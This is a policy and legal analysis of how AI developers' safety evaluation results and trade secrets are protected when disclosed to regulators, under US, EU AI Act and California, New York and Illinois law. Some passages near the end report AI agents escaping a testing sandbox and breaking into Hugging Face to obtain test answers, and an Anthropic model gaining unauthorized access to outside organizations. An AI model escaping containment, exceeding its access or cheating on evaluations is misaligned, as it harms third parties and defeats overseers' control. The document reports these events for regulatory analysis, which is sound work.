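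Officials sometimes leave for jobs at the companies they regulated or at those companies' rivals. The EU treaties require EU officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave office. Article 4 of the Directive also makes it unlawful to use or disclose a trade secret in breach of a duty of confidence, and a new employer that knows where the information came from can be liable too. The US exemption for government activity covers lawful conduct by a government body, so it would not protect a former official who sold a developer's methods.

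These rules will miss some cases because it is difficult to police what someone remembers. But developers already run this risk with their own researchers, who know far more than a regulator's staff and often move between competing companies. The extra risk from a few officials is probably small by comparison, though it would grow if an agency relied heavily on staff on loan from industry.

The risk that a regulator will pass trade secrets on is the hardest objection to answer, because some sharing is lawful. The FTC can share documents with other federal and state law enforcement agencies if those agencies certify that they will keep the documents confidential and use them only for official law enforcement. It can also share with foreign agencies under further conditions. Congress does not have to certify anything. The D.C. Circuit held that the FTC may not deny Congress access to confidential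 documents, even those containing trade secrets, and that courts must presume congressional committees will behave responsibly. Similarly, according to the law firm Covington (2022), other agencies cannot rely on the trade secrets exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold information from Congress.

The FTC must notify a company immediately when Congress asks for information that the company has marked confidential. Congress wrote that duty into law in May 1980, about eleven weeks after the *Owens-Corning* ruling struck out a similar condition. The notice gives a developer time to ask the committee for confidential treatment, but no right to stop the transfer. A developer whose secrets would be valuable to a political opponent or a well-connected rival has reason to be uncomfortable with this. But the objection is properly to Congress's access, and the same weakness exists for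 every other industry that the FTC investigates.

### Whether the EU AI Act confuses the two kinds of disclosure

Gauci argued on the Oxford Business Law Blog in July 2025 that the EU AI Act fails to distinguish publishing information from disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Gauci says a company can claim secrecy with little evidence, and the authorities must then litigate for the right to see the material. If that were correct, companies in the EU could in practice use trade-secret status to refuse a regulator, even if the argument for refusal is logically flawed.

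The claim goes too far as a reading of the Act. Article 78, the provision that Gauci criticizes, obliges authorities to protect confidential information. That duty would have little purpose if companies could withhold all such information from them. Articles 53 and 55, which set out the obligations of providers of general-purpose models, explicitly require authorities to apply Article 78 to whatever they obtain from these providers, including trade secrets. The Act also requires different disclosures for different audiences. For example, providers must publish a summary of their training data and give the AI Office fuller technical documentation on request.

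Gauci also treats the words "strictly necessary" in Article 78 as a high barrier to disclosure. As Gauci's later quotation shows, the phrase limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk. A developer can use this limit to fight an excessive request. But the limit concerns the regulator's need for the information, so a developer cannot rely on it merely by showing that the information is valuable.

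Gauci also cites Article 9 of the Directive as a model for regulators examining sensitive material, but that article governs lawsuits over misappropriated secrets.

Gauci's criticism of the Act's procedures is more persuasive. Gauci points out that the Act has no detailed process for settling disputes over secrecy, and proposes a 30-day deadline for companies to substantiate their claims, secure facilities where experts can examine algorithms, and panels of specialists to help the authorities. If a developer's model is already on sale, delaying disclosure can benefit it almost as much as refusing. However, the article gives no example of a company using Article 78 to refuse the AI Office information, and it appeared a year before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

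### What does limit a regulator

A developer may have no duty to report a result at all. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported that the United States has no single federal law aimed at companies building highly capable AI systems. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of some breaches of personal data. A worrying test score triggers neither rule, so a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if nobody has been harmed.

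The position became less certain in October. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi. The press accounts name no statute for this mandate. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so whether the mandate is binding depends on the existing powers of the agencies involved. Companies may well comply anyway, because the government has many other ways to put pressure on them. Even if the mandate is binding, it covers only incidents, and many important evaluation results describe things that have not happened yet.

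Without a reporting duty, a developer can stay silent until someone with the power to demand information asks for it. This offers the developer little protection, since the FTC did not need a special AI statute to send its demands.

Under the United States Code, an FTC demand must also state the conduct being investigated and the law that applies, and describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them. The documents must be relevant to that conduct. Suppose the FTC investigated the invented company for misleading parents about a chatbot's safety for children. Results on how the model responds to children would plainly be relevant, but the 400 biology questions probably would not be. The company could resist that part of the demand, but the outcome would depend on whether the questions were relevant, not on whether they were a trade secret.

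Legal professional privilege comes closest to the protection a developer might hope to get from trade secrecy. It covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and it generally lets the client withhold them from a regulator, however relevant they are. Madden, in *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, discusses it as a possible exception when the AI Office requests a provider's documentation. Privilege exists so that people can speak openly with their lawyers. It does not depend on the commercial value of the information, so even a very valuable training method can fall outside it.

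In the United States, having lawyers commission safety evaluations would protect less than a developer might expect. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether a score triggers a reporting duty would be privileged, but emailing the score to the lawyer would not make the score itself privileged.

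US law separately protects documents prepared because of expected litigation, but not if the company would have produced much the same document anyway. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for that kind of work, and the bank had not shown that the report would have looked different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

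A developer that tests every model before release would face the same difficulty, and a greater one if a law or its own published policy required the tests. It would have a much stronger claim for an evaluation ordered after a serious incident to help lawyers advise on who might be liable.

EU privilege is also narrower in whose advice it covers. In European Commission competition investigations, it covers communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, made for the client's defense. It does not cover advice from a company's own legal department. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same rule may well apply to its requests, but the courts have not settled this. If it does, a Californian developer whose in-house lawyers supervised an evaluation could find its file hardly protected in the EU, even if it is partly protected at home.

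### Withholding for reasons other than secrecy

Developers sometimes keep models or results from an authority for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

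The US government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a report in the Telegraph. Developers could again give the institute early access without angering the Trump administration.

The reversal did not change the models' commercial value or the institute's ability to keep a secret, so if trade secrecy had been the obstacle, it would have remained afterwards. The institute also relies on developers' cooperation, so Anthropic needed no legal ground to refuse. When a developer withholds something, it matters whether the authority had any power to insist, and whether the reason given is commercial, diplomatic or a matter of security. Stricter confidentiality might persuade a developer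 that fears its rivals, but it will not persuade one that is trying to stay on good terms with its own government.

### Employees who take results to an authority

A regulator can demand a result only if it knows or suspects that the result exists. The people best placed to tell it are often the developer's employees, who have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the United States Code, an individual is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity is not limited to employees, so a researcher at an outside evaluator could use it too. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If an employer sues someone it did not notify,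 it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person.

The immunity does not cover giving the information to a journalist or breaking into files to get it. The official who receives the information must belong to a federal, state or local government in the United States, so an employee who sent it to the AI Office in Brussels would not be protected. The employee must also suspect a violation of law, but withholding a dangerous result may be legal.

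California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, partly fills that last gap. It bars these developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A report on the second ground can qualify even if the developer has done nothing illegal. However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across a bad result might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

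The EU's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if the person wishes. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive supports such reports by requiring courts to dismiss a trade secrets claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct and wrongdoing are broader than illegality, so the Directive may protect an employee who reports that a developer misdescribed a dangerous result, even if it is unclear which rule the developer broke. It less clearly protects an employee who reports an alarming score that the developer handled honestly.

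## How the EU obtains evaluation results and protects them

Suppose the invented company is based in California and offers its model for sale in Europe. The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The AI Office can therefore obtain almost everything in the company's risk report, whether or not it is a trade secret. The company is protected mainly by the rules about who else may see the material, which become more detailed once the European Commission opens a formal case.

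### Documentation and the model report

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps performed by the computers). The invented model is assumed to exceed this threshold.

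Under Article 55, the company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model against theft. Article 53 requires it to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Under an annex, this documentation must include the computing power used in training and, for models with systemic risk, the evaluation criteria, metrics and results. The company must therefore record the exact compute figure, even though it is probably a trade secret.

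However, the provider has to give this documentation to the AI Office only on request.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, largely fills that gap for companies that sign it. Following this voluntary code is one way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to sending the AI Office a model report by the time they place the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. Signatories may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires them to.

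In the model report, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable, gives its evaluation results, and describes its safeguards and their limitations. The invented company would report its unresolved failure among those limitations. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The invented company would have to hand over at least five of its 400 biology questions with the model's answers, and the AI Office could ask for many more.

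The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may cut sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the summary must still describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level. The invented company could leave out its method, its questions, its exact compute and how the split-request attack works. Omitting the fact that a safeguard fails would be harder to defend, although the company has some discretion over what a "high-level" description includes. The company makes the cuts itself, but the AI Office has the full text and can compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

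In May 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories and called Meta the most prominent developer outside it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, but that chapter covers evaluation results. Companies that have not signed have the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in some other way. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines warn them to expect more requests for information. Because Meta has not signed, the AI Office may have to ask it for the kind of results that OpenAI provides routinely.

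### Requests, evaluations and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The most relevant provisions in the European Commission's online text of the Act are Article 91 on requests for information, Article 92 on evaluations and Article 101 on fines.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, plus any additional information needed to assess the provider's compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The article contains no exception for trade secrets.

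The invented company's scores are in the documentation, so the Commission can ask for them. The code of its testing software is probably additional information, so the Commission would need a reason why the written description was inadequate. An unexplained jump from 48% to 71% might be a sufficient reason.

If the answers are not enough for the Commission to assess compliance, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also start an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It may also demand access to the model through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model, or by other means, "including source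 code".

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaks the Act's main rules or intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request, misleads the Commission or denies it access. Christoph's article also gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but this does not appear in the official text of Article 101.

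Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply with these rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

### What Article 78 protects

Once the AI Office has the report, Article 78 governs what the Office may do with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the provision in full. The provision requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. The article separately lists public and national security interests that they must protect, so the AI Office would have to guard the invented company's attack technique as a danger even if it had no commercial value.

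Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by "AI systems" and for exercising their powers. The Act treats AI systems separately from models, but the limit also covers requests about models because it applies to the exercise of powers. In practice, the limit mostly affects how much data the AI Office can request and in what detail. If officials want to know whether the biology test was hard enough, 30 of the 400 questions might be sufficient. If they suspect that many of the questions contain errors, they may need all 400. An inquiry about biological risk would not justify a demand for the company's customer list.

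A company that stops answering because it thinks a request goes too far risks a fine. The Commission initially decides what information it needs, and if the company turns out to be wrong, it may already have incurred the fine.

Authorities must also maintain adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. It could plausibly argue that it needs evaluation files for much of that time, which would weaken the duty to delete them.

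Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 covers whistleblowers. It also protects people who disclose a secret when exercising freedom of expression, or to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognizes, and this last exception is potentially very broad. The cross-reference is awkward because Article 5 was written for people sued by trade-secret owners, while Article 78 mainly concerns officials.

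The exception in Article 78 can be read narrowly, as only preserving the defenses of journalists and whistleblowers, or broadly, as letting the AI Office publish a developer's secret whenever it thinks that doing so would expose wrongdoing. The narrow reading seems more likely, because the EU treaties separately bind Commission officials to professional secrecy and the exception does not remove that duty. But the wording is loose enough that a developer could not rule out the broad reading. On either reading, the exception applies only to commercial secrets and intellectual property, so it would not allow the release of information that authorities must protect for security reasons.

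Article 78 also allows some sharing. It does not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission could probably warn people that the model's safeguard was failing without explaining the attack. Where necessary, the Commission and member states may also pass confidential information, including a developer's results, to regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them.

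### Access to the model, and the outsiders who test it

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

Article 2 of the Regulation requires the Commission to specify, in a formal decision, what access it wants and by when. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can ask for source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model. The Commission can also inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees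 of the provider", and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

Such access goes far beyond the risk report, and a thorough test may well need it. An evaluator with only the public product may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a filter that blocks its answers. With employee-level access, the AI Office could test the model with the filter off and see what an attacker who bypassed it would find.

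The Commission may also order the provider to turn off logs of what the evaluators do. If the invented company could read the AI Office's prompts, it could train its next model on the test questions, or recognize the evaluators and treat their requests differently. But a company that has just given outsiders access to its weights has good reason to want logs, because they help it detect theft. The Regulation limits the Commission's power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. That should allow a compromise in which the company logs who connected and how much data left its servers, but not the prompts.

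Under Article 3, the Commission must consider an outside expert's independence before appointing them. It looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at any contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule still creates a practical problem because the people who know most about testing frontier models often learned to do so by working for frontier developers.

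Experts must commit to keeping what they see confidential and secure, and the treaty duty of professional secrecy applies to them as it does to officials. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss them if those arrangements fail. The company being evaluated may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission can end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

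### Before and after formal proceedings

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. Article 5 of the Regulation lets it use its investigative powers before then, so it can already send requests and test a model. It can also order urgent interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Some of the protections for secrets take effect later than these powers.

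| Protection | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality, cybersecurity, deletion and the "strictly necessary" limit (AI Act, Article 78) | At every stage |
| Access suited to the evaluation, and experts' independence and secrecy duties (Regulation, Articles 2 and 3) | During an evaluation, with or without formal proceedings |
| Specific ban on disclosing secrets, and notice before the Commission overrides a claim (Regulation, Article 9) | For information obtained for formal proceedings |
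| Unredacted file for named outside advisers only (Regulation, Article 8) | After the Commission sends its preliminary findings |

The burden on the company also changes when proceedings open. Before then, the Regulation gives the Commission no procedure for making a company justify its secrecy claims. The invented company could mark every page of its report "confidential" without defending the label. The AI Office would still see the report, so the label would not obstruct its assessment of the model.

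In formal proceedings, Article 9 lets the Commission demand much more. It can set a deadline for the company to substantiate its claim for each document or part of a document. The company may also have to provide a version with the secrets clearly redacted and a short description of each redaction that does not reveal the secret. For the testing method, the company might write "settings that control how often the model retries a task" and explain what a rival would gain from them. Generalities like those that failed xAI in California would probably fail here too.

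If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer could therefore lose protection for a valid trade secret by missing a deadline or refusing to separate the secret from the rest of a report. The Commission has discretion and would probably hesitate to expose information that is obviously valuable or dangerous. But the threat gives companies a strong reason to claim confidentiality for less information and to explain their claims more fully.

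The Commission may disclose even a properly substantiated secret if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still decide to disclose, but it must give reasons and wait at least one week after notifying the company of the decision. This leaves little time to go to court. The Regulation does not define an overriding interest. An introductory recital describes weighing the harm to whoever supplied the information against an accused provider's need to defend itself, so the information would usually go to that provider, not the public. Public requests for EU documents follow separate rules.

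Article 8 governs the accused provider's access to the file. Suppose the Commission accuses the invented company of understating its model's biological risk, and its evidence includes a rival's test results. The company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the rival's secrets removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full, unredacted file, except for the Commission's internal documents and those of other authorities. They may use it only for the case and related proceedings, and the Commission can require them to read some of it on its premises. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told and given assurances that the adviser no longer has access to the file.

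This arrangement is stricter than the one in the Trade Secrets Directive, which provides for at least one person from each party to see the protected documents. Here the company's own engineers see only the redacted version. This protects the rival well, but the people who best understand the company's model cannot check all the evidence against the company. The outside advisers can ask to show the company a fuller version or to have more advisers join them, but the Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold a document from the advisers if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its importance to the defense.

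Under Article 9, anyone who volunteers documents for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to them under Article 8. The wording is unclear about documents that a company volunteered months before proceedings opened, so a cautious developer would mark its trade secrets from the start.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

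Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored the use of released models. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer the second.

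Two incidents from the summer then became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. On September 11, a Commission spokesperson said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October 9, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*).

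Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

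As of December 6, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that they could open in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 78 therefore protects the companies' replies, but the Regulation's procedures for substantiating and overriding secrecy claims have not yet been used in these cases.

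The companies may have a stronger objection than trade secrecy, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions think the exemption means the Act does not apply to testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

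Article 55 gives the Commission's position some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption also gives a developer little justification for withholding tests of a model it later sells, since the model's documentation must cover how the developer tested it. The exemption matters most for models that a developer uses internally and never releases. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might be unable to compel developers to share results about some of the most capable models, even if it could keep those results secret.

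### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, called the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". The unit responsible for models with systemic risk was small, and the pool of independent evaluators able to test frontier models was even smaller. The nonprofit Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It later signed an open letter to EU leaders with other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

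The European Commission's guidance on the start of enforcement says that the AI Office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs. The office prefers to begin by discussing a developer's practices informally, in technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers when those are not enough. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the office was also hiring. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. He thought the first requests showed that the office had "done its homework".

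These replies answer part of the criticism. Dialogue takes few resources and can get a lot of information from a cooperative company, and the AI Office can evidently write detailed questions. But neither point shows that the office can find a mistake in a developer's results. Outside experts could help, but the best qualified may have recent contracts with the developers. To check the invented company's score of 71%, the AI Office would need biologists to judge the questions and engineers to rerun the test with the company's own software.

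## What California, New York and Illinois require

No American state would routinely receive a risk report from the invented company nearly as detailed as the one the EU's code of practice requires. California collects only short summaries and incident reports in confidence, and New York and Illinois have copied much of California's wording.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must publish little more than a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, so it can withhold all its evaluation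 results. The invented company exceeds both the compute and revenue limits.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of the developer or user. The law does not cover test results on political bias, for example.

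A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it runs internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to comply with the framework they publish, so their commitments are enforceable only to the extent that they are specific.

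A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. A model counts as released when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report.

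The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

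Nobody can obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers whole documents, so the developer does not have to show that any sentence in them is a trade secret. The legislature's stated reason was that the documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents that contains only anonymized and aggregated information.

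The state may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That permission does not mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call such limits confusing because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

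### Redactions, and summaries that need none

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer initially decides what is necessary. The law gives officials no express power to demand the full text, although it should still exist if the attorney general subpoenas it within those five years.

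A developer may never need this clause to withhold evaluation results. Suppose the invented company publishes one sentence: "We tested the model for biological risk, with help from outside biologists, and it stayed below our threshold." That arguably summarizes the assessment, its result and the outsiders' part in it, but it leaves out both scores, the testing method and the exact compute. These omissions are not redactions, because the company cut nothing from the document it published. The company therefore does not have to explain them, the five-year rule does not cover the omitted material, and there is no trade-secret claim for anyone to challenge.

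The main limit is the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The company would probably break the ban if it published the 48% score as the model's best and withheld the 71%, but probably not if it published neither. Similarly, because one safeguard fails one time in five, the company could hardly write that its safeguards "reliably block" forbidden requests, but it could say that it has safeguards and keeps improving them.

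Developers have as much discretion over the confidential summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. The redaction clause applies only to published documents, so it gives developers no right to black out parts of these summaries, but they write the summaries themselves and can leave the sensitive parts out. Arnold and Llerena add that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover internal use, but it has no equivalent of the random samples in the EU's code.

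### How the three laws differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) replaced the original text with one modeled closely on California's law. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) on July 6, 2026.

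| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Developer must publish | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results for each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of its findings |
| Goes only to the state | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
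| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same |
| Explanation needed | Character and justification of each redaction, as far as the grounds allow | Same | Same |
| Can officials demand the unredacted version under the law itself? | No express power | No express power, but the state can add reporting duties by regulation | No express power; the auditor sees it |
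| How long the developer must keep it | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; for the audit report, as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them.

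New York's most important addition is the power to make rules. A new developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples include information gathered after an incident. The wording looks broad enough for the office to require more of the evidence behind a developer's summary, such as scores, test conditions or sample transcripts, without new legislation. A developer might argue, however, that such a rule went beyond the law's purpose.

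It also gives developers less assurance about who else will read their reports. The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. When it does, it "may consider" the risk to trade secrets, whereas California must consider that risk. The reports remain exempt from public-records requests after the office shares them. The amending text's exemption for internal-use assessments cites section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error that a court would disregard, but a cautious developer might ask the office to confirm that.

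Illinois is the first of the three states to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

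The state then receives a redacted audit report. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it on the same grounds. A private auditor in Illinois will see material that state officials may not. But the law exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that officials hold, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to get one sometimes, perhaps through a subpoena.

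The audit tests whether the developer complied with its duties, not whether the model is safe. But those duties include following the framework and not misleading people about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who compared the invented company's file with its one-sentence summary could report that the summary was misleading. Neither California nor New York provides for anyone to make that comparison routinely.

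### Did the laws cover the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. As Arnold and Llerena recount, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test answers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California later filed. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

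Only California's law was in force, but all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the case is a test of all three laws. The definition has four categories. One covers tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, and another covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

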